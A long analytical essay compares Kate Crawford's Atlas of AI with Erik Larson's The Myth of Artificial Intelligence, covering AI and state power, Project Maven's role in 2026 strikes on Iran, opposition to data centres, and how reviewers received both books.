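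The largest possible harm is financial. Doctorow expects the AI boom to end in a crash and a serious recession, which would hurt people whose pensions are invested in index funds. He thinks the crash will leave behind cheap models that run on a laptop and do useful work such as transcription. ICWA's reviewer notes that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has also warned about high valuations and heavy debt. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, and economists could then measure a cost of the hype. It wouldn't show that AI is useless, since many British investors lost their savings in the 1840s on railways that trains still use.

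## How does AI concentrate power, and what can the public do about it?

Crawford closes *Atlas of AI* with a chapter on the state, a conclusion called "Power" and a short piece on private spaceflight. In all three she argues that AI adds to the power of already powerful governments and companies, because they pay for it and decide what it is for. Some of the best evidence for this has appeared since she wrote the book. By 2026, Project Maven, which she describes as a small piece of a larger Pentagon plan, had become a system that helped strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. The public's clearest victories so far have been in local disputes over the building of data centres.

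### From the Snowden files to the licence-plate camera

In 2014 the film-maker Laura Poitras gave Crawford access to the NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Crawford describes two of the agency's programs. Treasure Map aimed to plot every device on the internet in near real time. Foxacid tricked people into visiting a web page that installed software on their computers, which sent information back to the NSA. She presents the archive as a record of how spies began to use machine learning, but Foxacid is ordinary hacking. In an earlier essay, *Asking the Oracle*, Crawford had compared the archive to the oracle at Delphi because "you never find an easy answer" in it.

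Crawford is most interested in the habit of collecting everything, looking for patterns and acting on them without knowing much about the person. In a "signature strike", for example, American drones killed people whose phone records and movements resembled a terrorist's, even if nobody knew their names. Crawford supports her criticism with a 2014 report by the legal charity Reprieve, which found that attempts to kill 41 men had killed about 1,147 people. Because those 41 were named targets rather than targets of signature strikes, the figure shows how bad the intelligence was even when the military knew whom it wanted.

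Crawford then describes the same habit in ordinary policing. Palantir, a data company that Peter Thiel co-founded, first worked for the Pentagon and the CIA. It later built an app called Falcon for the American immigration agency, whose officers used it in 2018 to raid almost a hundred 7-Eleven shops. Another company, Vigilant Solutions, photographs the licence plates of passing cars and sells access to the records. The immigration agency limits its own data collection near schools and churches, but those limits restrict it much less when it buys the data from Vigilant. This is probably the best argument in the chapter, because it shows specifically how outsourcing lets a government avoid its own rules.

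The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent more than two years observing the Los Angeles police, who used Palantir's software alongside a points system. People gained points for things such as a violent offence, and one more point each time the police stopped them. Officers watched people with high scores more closely, which led to more stops and more points. Two men who behaved identically could get very different scores if one lived in a heavily patrolled area. Crawford describes the points system in the present tense, but the police had already dropped it in 2019 after a critical review by their inspector general.

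Governments can harm people even with simple software. MiDAS, a Michigan system for catching benefit fraud, treated almost any discrepancy in a claim as suspicious, and wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Crawford says governments often claim they can't be responsible for a system they don't understand. She and the legal scholar Jason Schultz propose that courts should sometimes treat the companies that build such systems as part of the state, so that people could sue them for violating constitutional rights.

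### Google leaves Maven, and comes back to the Pentagon

The American military has paid for AI research since the 1950s, but HASTAC's reviewer notes that Crawford's account of these ties is mostly about the 2010s. By then, technology companies had the best engineers and computers. Ash Carter, the defense secretary from 2015 to 2017, wanted to use the companies' work to stay ahead of rivals, as the United States had once done with nuclear weapons.

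Project Maven began in April 2017. The Pentagon wanted analysts to be able to select a vehicle or person and see every drone clip in which it appeared. It was willing to use the software when it was only 80 per cent complete. Google won the first contract. Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet and was then a chief scientist at the company, told colleagues in an email to "avoid at all costs any mention or implication of AI".

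Google's staff found out about the Maven contract in 2018, and more than 3,100 of them signed a letter demanding that the company cancel it. Google gave up the contract, withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons. Crawford treats the episode as evidence of a deep split in the industry, but she doubts that anyone could enforce the principles.

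She was right to. The Pentagon scrapped the cloud contract in 2021 and divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons. Maven also continued. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Palantir replaced Google shortly after it left and has been the main contractor since. The protest letter changed what Google did for several years, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the system.

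### A thousand targets in a day

Besides searching video, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, as Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes. It then works out which unit is best placed to hit a target and drafts a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the weapons. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary announced that Maven would become a "program of record", a permanent part of the military, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

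The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared much of the list before the war, so this rate doesn't show how fast software chose targets.

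Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in March that people would remember this as the first major war in which AI played a central part. He also said AI let American forces do more than twice as much in a day with far fewer analysts. He had a commercial interest in these claims, but if he was right about the analysts, fewer people were there to notice mistakes.

### What happened at Minab

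On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Air Force Times noted that the school had been there for several years and had its own website. Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

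The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school in Iran had been hit, but that the government had not directly accepted blame. That month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). It had still not done so by 26 November.

Information about the cause therefore comes from leaks. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that bad intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed. The newsletter's headline mentions only one of these four causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* emphasises human failures instead. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site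 was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, blames failures in the military's databases, including a missed note that the building was a school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If a database lists a school as part of a military base, a program that plans strikes from that database will plan one on the school, and in a narrow sense it will be working correctly. But nobody has established publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed a target that people had already listed. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images, or whether a slower process would have included one.

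Early reports also linked the strike to Anthropic's model Claude. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he doesn't know how the military used Claude and that a human made the final decision.

A human decision is only a safeguard if the human has time and good information. If checking a target against recent images and public maps takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The half-hour is a guess, but a military with over a million people could find enough reviewers even if each check took ten times as long. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth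 cut it back dramatically soon after taking office. This supports Crawford's view that we should look at the people and institutions behind a system rather than treat the technology as an independent actor.

Crawford would also object to a debate that is only about accuracy. After the Google protest, the company's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said people in technology worried about the military using their work "to kill people incorrectly". Crawford thought this changed the subject from whether to use AI in war to how precisely it kills. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, raised a similar problem when he spoke to Newsweek about the war with Iran, which was still fighting nine months later. He said targeting systems produce as many strikes as possible but don't address whether more strikes will win the war.

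### Who owns the computers?

Crawford argues that AI concentrates power partly because it is so expensive to build at scale. She adds that the public has subsidised its owners. Before Google built its data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, its lobbyists negotiated with local officials for six months and obtained tax exemptions, cheap electricity and use of a fibre-optic network that the city had built.

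The sums are much larger now than in 2021. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta told investors they expected to spend a combined $490 billion to $520 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Some of Amazon's share pays for warehouses, but most of the total is for AI and cloud computing. By comparison, the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, has a budget of about $9 billion a year.

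Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The table gives scores based on common industry estimates from around 2025.

| What the companies sell | Market leaders | Approximate share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
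| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | At least 8,100 |
| AI chips for data centres | Nvidia | 80% | At least 6,400 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% | About 1,500 |

The chip market is far more concentrated than the cloud market. Crawford writes that Amazon has "nearly half" of the cloud industry, which was about right in 2019 for rented computing power but too high for the cloud as a whole. Nvidia's share of the chip market is also uncertain, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. But even a 60 per cent share would add 3,600 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares.

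Not all the leading AI models come from companies that were already dominant. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. But both needed support from established companies. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

The main evidence against Crawford is that people can now get good AI without going through any of these companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced, and run it on their own machines. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on one widely used index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The cost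 of reaching a given test score is also dropping about 13-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). For one level of performance on a difficult science test, it fell 750-fold in under eighteen months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

Both developments spread the use of AI more than the control of it. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, has a trillion numbers. At one byte each, they would fill thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a university could afford but most households could not. The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to release them for free. Alibaba, long a leading publisher of open models, did not release its newest flagship openly, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). But nobody can recall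 a model once people have downloaded it, so its users have a security that subscribers lack.

Crawford is therefore right about chips and computing, but only partly right about AI as a whole. A few companies decide what to build at the frontier, but far more people than she expected can use what was at the frontier a year ago. In the *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), her former colleagues at the AI Now Institute object to the industry's direction "whether or not the technology even works well". Control by a few companies may be more worrying if the technology is capable than if it is useless.

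Governments and AI companies also protect one another. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reports that the Trump administration defended Elon Musk's data centre in federal court by saying its AI had helped with strikes on Iran. People who oppose a data centre may therefore also have to answer the government's military arguments for it.

Crawford's closing piece, "Space", describes what some owners want to do with the wealth. Jeff Bezos fears that growing energy demand will exhaust the Earth, and hopes to move heavy industry off the planet. Crawford drives to his rocket base in West Texas and takes a photograph from the roadside, and two black pickup trucks follow her closely as she leaves. Space ventures like his were only loosely connected to AI in 2021, but the connection is closer now that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has bought his AI company, xAI,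 partly to put data centres in orbit.

### Why Crawford doubts "AI for the people"

Crawford rejects the idea of sharing AI's concentrated power through an "AI for the people". She thinks AI's infrastructure tends so strongly towards central control that democratising it would be like "democratizing weapons manufacturing in the service of peace". She also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house.

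The comparison with weapons suits Maven but not every use of AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe Māori. It asked speakers for recordings, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and built its system on free software from the Mozilla Foundation. Te Hiku didn't need a giant data centre, and its tool helps a language that a colonial government had tried to suppress. Crawford's argument is stronger for the largest models, which no broadcaster could train.

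Crawford also has little faith in ethics codes. Europe alone had 128 in 2019, and few were enforceable. She calls instead for a "politics of refusal". People usually ask where they can apply AI, and she wants them to ask first why they should. If there is no good answer, she wants them to refuse it rather than clean up the data afterwards. Her examples are cities that banned facial recognition or stopped using software to predict crime, and students who protested against grades set by an algorithm. She hopes that campaigns for workers, the climate, racial justice and privacy will join forces, but doesn't say which laws they should demand.

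Bender and Hanna also call for refusal, but Afary explains that theirs includes a personal boycott, in which anyone worried about AI stops using it. A boycott depends on millions of separate decisions, whereas a city can refuse facial recognition by a majority vote. Neither is permanent. New Orleans, for example, banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, but the city loosened its ban in 2022 to allow it for some crimes.

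### Opposition to data centres

Refusal has spread furthest in the fight over data centres, which local councils often have the power to reject. The research institute Data & Society did 18 months of fieldwork in Pennsylvania for its report *The AI Factory* (2026). Two of its researchers and Hannah Sassaman, an organiser in Philadelphia, discuss the report with Hendrix (2026) in *Pennsylvania is a Swing-State Case Study for Data Center Politics*.

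Supporters of data centres in Pennsylvania like to recall the state's history of coal and steel. The researcher Maia Woluchem says those memories are traumatic for many residents. One organiser called a data centre an "AI factory" and said it was "as extractive as mining". This language is close to Crawford's, but Woluchem traces it to the state's past.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has promoted a $20 billion investment by Amazon, which is to begin with two sites. Sassaman, who is campaigning against these projects, says the offer is poor because data centres create few permanent jobs. Philadelphia's planning commission estimated one for every 5,000 square feet, so a data centre of a million square feet would employ 200 people. She also objects to the effect on electricity bills. Pennsylvania shares an electricity market with Virginia, which has far more data centres, so Pennsylvania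 households can end up paying for buildings in another state. However, Loudoun County in Virginia gets more than a third of its general budget from taxes on data centres, which allows it to charge homeowners less.

Robinson (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is the Newest Frontier*, describes similar protests from Ireland to Chile and Malaysia and regards them as a worldwide class struggle. That view is hard to reconcile with Pennsylvania, where Sassaman describes an "incredibly diverse" opposition in both big cities and rural counties. Many of these opponents may only want lower bills and a quiet road.

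Estimates of the opposition's success depend on what is counted. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that $98 billion worth of American projects were blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Most of that total was delayed rather than blocked, and developers' announced budgets are often optimistic. The news site Heatmap counted only cancellations and found at least 25 in 2025 that followed local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

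Some places have temporarily stopped all new data center construction. St Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium in August 2025. That December, more than 230 environmental groups called for a national moratorium, as did Senator Bernie Sanders. By February 2026, when New York legislators proposed a pause of at least three years, at least five other states had considered similar bills. Bills are much easier to introduce than to pass, so the proposals show political interest rather than results.

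A local refusal may also move or change a project without stopping it. Tucson's city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer went ahead outside the city's control. Residents had failed to stop the project, but its new design used far less water for cooling, which matters in a desert.

There is no good evidence that *Atlas of AI* or Larson's book caused any of this. Amsterdam and Singapore had both halted new data centres in 2019, before either book was published. Afary writes only that a movement "seems to be emerging" in the United States and that Crawford's book, among others, could help it develop a positive programme.

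### Can the resistance win?

Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, argues for local control. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she tells Mahale in the interview *How the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*. She also helped create the AI Resist List, which collects examples of grassroots campaigns around the world to show that the industry's plans are not inevitable. Te Hiku Media, which she describes in her book, is a good model for a system with one clear purpose. But local control can't do much about Maven, which belongs to a national government, or about an electricity market that covers thirteen states.

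In *The AI-Energy-Fascism Nexus*, Anne Pasek (2026) complains that people who begin by asking how to stop a data centre end up swapping links about billionaires' strange beliefs. She calls this the "assholes critique" and admits that it is satisfying, but argues that what someone believes "doesn't tell us much about what they can *do*". Even a billionaire needs a board, regulators, power companies and a public that tolerates him.

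Pasek would rather study those alliances. During Trump's first term, big technology companies publicly opposed his withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and lobbied for clean energy. Now they need electricity quickly, and she thinks this has allied them with energy companies and a far-right government, although the three want different things. If so, opponents can look for the partner with the least to gain. Electricity customers or company shareholders may object to a project for reasons unrelated to Musk's views on Mars.

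This is the most useful advice of the three. Crawford's "Space" can fairly be criticized for not following it, since the chapter says more about Bezos's boyhood dreams than about who could stop him. Pasek doesn't entirely follow it herself. She calls the pursuit of human-level AI "obviously foolish" and the boom a bubble certain to end badly, but she doesn't argue for either claim in her opening pages, and her strategy doesn't depend on them.

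Larson agrees that power is concentrating but thinks resistance is close to hopeless. In "After AI" he writes that "nothing short of revolution will stop Silicon Valley", because its path is "also the path we all joyfully stepped on". He expects regulation to produce only token restraints. He thinks people will get used to AI as they did to Google. In 2008 Nicholas Carr asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making us stupid, and Larson wonders who would raise that objection today. He does leave some room for a decisive political moment or a new invention to change this.

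Governments did challenge Google, but over its market power rather than its effect on our minds. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, and Larson could fairly call that outcome a token restraint.

His argument is strong against a boycott, since a movement that asks people to give up something they find useful every day will probably stay small. It is much weaker against collective refusal, because people can support limits on a technology they still use. Drivers have voted for speed limits and cleaner exhausts without giving up their cars, and a Tucson resident can use a chatbot and still object to a data centre.

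## How have reviewers and scholars judged the two books?

Most reviewers liked the book they reviewed, and several drew conclusions from it that its author had avoided. Both books found readers who had a use for them, although neither Crawford nor Larson started the protests against data centres. Socialists, historians of technology and advocates of regulation took up *Atlas of AI*. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* appealed more to humanists, conservatives and the investor Peter Thiel, although it contains little politics.

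### What scholars did with Crawford

*Science* and *Nature* both reviewed *Atlas of AI* within two months. In her *Nature* review, *AI — the people and places that make, use and manage it* (2021), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum paired it with Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which is about getting machine-learning systems to do what people want, and found them complementary. She also complained that current AI "identifies patterns, not meaning", which is closer to Larson's subject than to Crawford's.

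In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) softened Crawford's best-known sentence, writing that AI is "not only artificial". She accepts Crawford's account of the mines and the data workers but proposes milder remedies, including regulation, technical standards, impact assessments and professional codes of conduct. Crawford has little faith in such codes and wants people to refuse some uses of AI.

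In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, a review for the cultural journal *boundary 2*, Jansen and Pooley similarly compare Crawford with the law professor Frank Pasquale. His *New Laws of Robotics* proposes, for example, that AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, and that every system should identify its owner. They call Pasquale the reformist and Crawford the more radical of the two, but warn against exaggerating the difference.

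Scholars of technology and society responded most favorably. Cugurullo praised Crawford for connecting fields that could explain AI better together than separately. The Society for the History of Technology awarded *Atlas of AI* its *Sally Hacker Prize 2022* (2022), and the judges called the book a model for both cultural history and technology studies.

Zahid Ali (2023), reviewing Atlas of AI for an American anthropology forum, admired Crawford's journeys but noted that she never calls them ethnography, the long-term study of people's lives. A visit to a mine can't show how living beside it for years affects people. Ali asked anthropologists to follow her work with more local research, like the existing studies of India's biometric identity scheme.

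Ali's own review suggests why such research matters. He writes that lithium mining uprooted the population of Clayton Valley, where Silver Peak lies, but Crawford reports no expulsions there. Turning Point's reviewer gives the same impression. These two careful readers made the same mistake probably because the chapter moves too quickly between Nevada's lithium and the expulsions elsewhere.

### A Marxist reading

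In an August 2026 review in the socialist journal New Politics, Afary writes that one of Crawford's main contributions is to criticise capitalism for how it controls people's time at work, not only for how it divides wealth. She compares software that turns feelings into numbers to the way capitalism, in Marx's account, reduces many kinds of labour to one uniform quantity.

Afary makes Crawford sound more Marxist than she is. She reports Crawford as saying that reform leaves "relations of production" untouched, which is Marx's term for who owns the means of production and who works for them. Crawford's phrase was "the underlying logics of production", according to a review posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The word "logics" is vague enough that readers can substitute their own theory. The GitHub reviewer complains that Crawford uses it to mean methods, effects or values without saying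 which.

*Atlas of AI* was still useful outside the left. Stella Fritzell, reviewing it for the academic network HASTAC, expected it to appeal mainly to people who already disliked AI, because others would have little reason to open it. But Wharton Magazine's *A Critical Examination of Artificial Intelligence*, published by a business school, treats Crawford's approach as a tool for cost-benefit analysis. Evangelical Focus' *‘Atlas of AI’ by Kate Crawford* (2023) presented the book to Christian readers. Reviewers aren't typical readers, though, so Fritzell may still be right about other people.

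### The case against *Atlas of AI*

One common objection to Atlas of AI is that much of it isn't about AI. The GitHub reviewer's best example is TrueTime, a Google clock that keeps computers in distant data centres synchronised. Without something like it, a website could sell the last concert ticket to two people. Crawford discusses TrueTime in her labour chapter as part of a history of controlling time, but the reviewer can't see how it helps anyone exploit workers. The reviewer also points out that much of her material applies equally well to batteries and digital currencies.

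This criticism is fair when applied to the chapters on minerals and labour and to the word "extraction". It works less well against the chapters on data, classification and emotion recognition, because training a program on labelled pictures of people is specific to machine learning. The GitHub reviewer also thought these chapters were among the best.

The reviewer also objected that nobody disputed Crawford's statement that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because nobody claimed to have built real intelligence. Some people now claim they have, so the statement has become more controversial since she wrote it and needs more argument than she gave it.

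Reviewers also noticed that Crawford says little about AI's benefits. Jansen and Pooley point out that she leaves out medicine, a field in which Pasquale describes software that helps doctors tell malignant moles from harmless ones. Dignum had worked on a study that found AI could help with 134 of the targets in the United Nations' development goals and hinder 59. Crawford wants people to ask whether a use of AI is worth having, and they can't answer that from a list of harms, even if she could reply that companies already advertise the benefits.

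A reviewer for AI and Faith thought Crawford's criticisms were not very different from the worries about AI in popular magazines, and credited her mainly with combining them into one story. The reviewer is right about the Amazon hiring program and the five-car estimate, which journalists had covered before her, but less so about her work in the Snowden archive or her interview with Abdi Muse about Amazon's refusal to discuss the picking rate. Still, most of what is new in the book is the arrangement. T. D. Wilson (2021), editor of the journal Information Research, called the book excellent but wasn't persuaded that it was an atlas.

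The complaint about remedies is the most damaging, because Crawford ends with a call to action. *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a 2024 HASTAC review of her conclusion, finds no programme or strategy for uniting the movements she names. The reviewer, a doctoral student who teaches social work, also thinks Crawford uses Audre Lorde's line about the master's tools to dismiss other uses of AI without examining them. The review mentions one alternative, the Public AI Network, which wants publicly governed systems. Crawford may be right that public ownership wouldn't change much, but she doesn't argue the point against a real proposal.

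*Atlas of AI* is about power, but the reviewer for SCL, a British society for computer law, regretted that it doesn't discuss algorithmic collusion, in which competing companies' pricing programs keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it.

Few of these critics checked Crawford's facts. She wrote that running a language program emits as much carbon as five cars. The GitHub reviewer noticed that the figure was not for running a program, but wrongly took it to be for training a single one. Historians gave the book a prize, and none of the reviewers mentioned here questioned its incorrect claims that a ton of gutta-percha required 900,000 trees and that Stephen Jay Gould reweighed Morton's skulls.

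### Why Larson appealed to humanists, conservatives and Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel endorsed Larson's book when it came out. According to Mind Matters' *New Book Massively Debunks Our “AI Overlords”* (2021), he valued it most for showing that reverence for AI holds back progress by belittling human intelligence. Endorsements are meant to sell books, but this one fits what Thiel had already written. *Zero to One* (2014) argues that computers complement people rather than replace them. One of its examples is Thiel's own company Palantir, whose software finds patterns for human analysts to judge.

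Palantir is also one of the main companies in Crawford's chapter on the state. Thiel emphasises how the software makes an analyst more capable, while Crawford is concerned with the people being watched. Larson's argument doesn't help to decide between them, because even if machines can't replace human judgement, it still matters whose judgement they support.

The political implications of the two books partly explain why they attracted different readers. Larson defends the individual mind against machines and large managed projects, and he says little about wages or ownership. A libertarian or a religious conservative can agree with him without wanting new regulations or stronger unions. Crawford's argument supports collective action, because no individual can block a data centre or change a warehouse's picking rate.

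Hasselberger's review in *The New Atlantis*, which describes its outlook as "humane dissent from technocracy", is the most thoughtful of the humanist reviews. He argues that Larson relies too much on logic. Larson worries most about harm to science, whereas Hasselberger worries that courts, hospitals and employers are giving authority to systems that understand nothing about people. He also criticises software that sorts faces into preset emotional categories, which is one of Crawford's main concerns.

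In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, the British magazine The Critic published a much bolder review. Its reviewer declared the fantasy of artificial general intelligence "well and truly dead" and thought the problem of getting machines to hold normal conversations was probably insurmountable. The reviewer also wrote that a machine can't prove anything unless a conscious being is there to understand the proof. That may be a sensible view of what proof means, but a machine could still find a proof that people can understand.

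Not every reviewer read Larson from the political right. *Man beats machine*, an Indian review on paranjoy.in, opens with the Industrial Revolution, colonial rule and the rush for cheap raw materials. Larson's book isn't about any of these, so the opening would better suit a review of *Atlas of AI*. David Shaywitz reviewed both books for the *Wall Street Journal*. In an extract that booksellers reprint, he points to what he calls "learned passivity", or assuming that AI will solve our problems for us, a habit Crawford also dislikes.

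### From "not yet" to "never"

The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, did more than anyone else to keep attention on Larson's book. Its website Mind Matters has published articles by and about him for years. In a note below Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the centre behind the site asks for donations to explore AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Larson's book suits that purpose because it argues that computers can't think the way we do.

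William Dembski's review describes Larson's position accurately. Dembski says that Larson doesn't claim human-level AI is impossible and treats it as "a live possibility" throughout. He repeatedly adds "for now" when he explains what computers can't do.

Dembski's qualified claim about the limits of computers gave way to absolute ones in stages. In a note he added when he posted his *Review of Erik Larson’s THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* on his own site, Dembski (2021) said that computers "most likely will never" perform abduction. Mind Matters quoted this careful version that same month but concluded that some human thought processes are "just not computations, period". In a later long essay, *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, Dembski wrote that human-level AI "will now and ever remain" science fiction. He compared the project to the Tower of Babel, and Mind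 Matters used the comparison as the headline of *Dembski* (2024).

Dembski is entitled to go further than Larson, and he gives arguments of his own. To support his point that any set of facts fits many explanations, he cites the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which he takes to mean that any consistent set of statements has infinitely many models. But a model in this sense is a mathematical structure in which the statements are true, and it needn't explain why anything happened.

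Dembski also assumed that programmers have to put a machine's knowledge in by hand. He wrote that even the best Go programs need many explicitly programmed rules and heuristics. This was already out of date, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned to beat earlier versions of AlphaGo by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules of the game.

Dembski says his later essay is mainly philosophical and scientific, and that it uses religious language to illuminate the subject. But he also writes that people who think human-level AI is possible reduce humans to machines, which gives him a reason to reject the idea regardless of the evidence. Larson wanted the possibility of human-level AI treated as an open scientific question.

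Some criticism of AI crossed political lines. In 2021 Mind Matters also asked whether the story of an AI takeover mainly benefits big technology companies, because people are less likely to criticise something they think is inevitable. Bender and Hanna later made much the same argument from the left.

### The case against *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*

Larson's reviewers disagreed about what he believes, and he is partly to blame. The Independent Institute's reviewer found his idea of abduction vague and his subtitle too strong. The reviewer also noticed that Larson mocks popular dreams of human-level AI as kitsch, yet calls human-level AI "the goal" and an "emotional lighthouse" for the field. When the reviewer later heard him speak at a conference, Larson seemed more convinced than in the book that trying to create a mind was futile.

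Andrew Cox (2024), writing in an information science journal, came to the opposite conclusion, that Larson assumes human-level AI should be the ultimate goal and never considers that computers might be unable to replicate human thinking. The second claim is wrong, since Larson explicitly leaves that possibility open. But Cox is right that Larson hardly asks whether anyone should want human-level AI.

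The most useful criticism came from the Australian writer Broad (2021), in *Ghosts in the machine*. Larson explains that Google Translate translated "pen" in "the box is in the pen" as a writing pen rather than a playpen because it picked the most likely translation. Broad points out that it changed "she" to "he" in "she is a doctor" for the same reason, because male doctors are more common in the text it learned from. Prejudice in the data would therefore have been further evidence for Larson's argument that machines lack context, but he mentions bias only briefly, near the end, as something that has "become trendy" to worry about.

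Better inference wouldn't completely solve that problem, because people are good at abduction and can still be prejudiced, so Larson's book can't replace Crawford's. Cox goes further and thinks the assumptions about people that Crawford finds in AI's categories are a more fundamental problem than our poor understanding of intelligence. But either problem can occur without the other.

Cox also says Larson plays down what data-driven AI had achieved, and this complaint has held up best. Hasselberger quotes Larson's verdict that machine reading comprehension was "pitiful". In January 2021, three months before the book appeared, models from Microsoft and Google had passed the average human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that included reading comprehension and Winograd schemas. The models may have relied partly on shortcuts, as they had on earlier tests, but Larson needed to make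 that argument in a book about the limits of deep learning. Most reviewers in 2021 took his description of the field on trust.

### Who paid the authors?

Crawford wrote Atlas of AI, an attack on the technology industry, while working for Microsoft. She answered questions about this in a 2021 interview with the Guardian, but the book is better evidence about her independence than anything she could say. It criticises Microsoft for collecting millions of photographs of faces without permission and names the company among those selling emotion recognition, though it gives far more attention to Amazon and Google. This could have an innocent explanation, since Microsoft had no equivalent of Amazon's warehouses and Google held the Maven contract. The text doesn't show whether she would have written more about Microsoft if she had worked elsewhere.

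The Thiel Foundation's grant to Larson was for his second book, so it can't have paid for the arguments in the first. He had also held those views for years. Broad notes that Larson warned in a 2015 *Atlantic* essay that faith in intelligent machines would lower the value we put on our own intelligence. The grant is more relevant to *Augmented Human Intelligence*, which will recommend AI that supports human judgement, much as Thiel did in 2014. We can't judge whether either author's arguments are right from their funding.

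### Evidence or slogans?

Afary's work is an example of how people can use Crawford's evidence and slogans in 2026, and of the risks of doing so. Afary repeats that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and presents the book's old estimates of carbon and water as current. She also says Crawford discusses large language models, but the book barely mentions them and focuses on mug shots, warehouses and labelled pictures.

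Other writers use Crawford's vocabulary with their own evidence. In her introduction she calls for new ways to understand "the empires of AI", a phrase Ali quotes. Karen Hao, who interviewed her for MIT Technology Review in 2021, published *Empire of AI* in 2025, with her own reporting from places such as Chile. Julian Posada writes of "platform extractivism", drawing on his own interviews with data workers. The shared words don't prove that Hao or Posada got the idea from Crawford, since writers were discussing empire and extractivism long before her. But applying her vocabulary to new evidence is a better way to use *Atlas of AI* than copying its numbers, because the industry has grown so much since 2021.

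Larson's book is harder to use in this way. His claim that human-level AI isn't inevitable can still be quoted, but his best examples were sentences that machines couldn't understand then and can now. Researchers now study the problem he wrote about by testing language models on detective stories and medical diagnoses, which gives them much better evidence than he had. Epoch AI's experiment is a better starting point than Winograd's sentence about the councilmen for arguing today that machines are bad at finding explanations.
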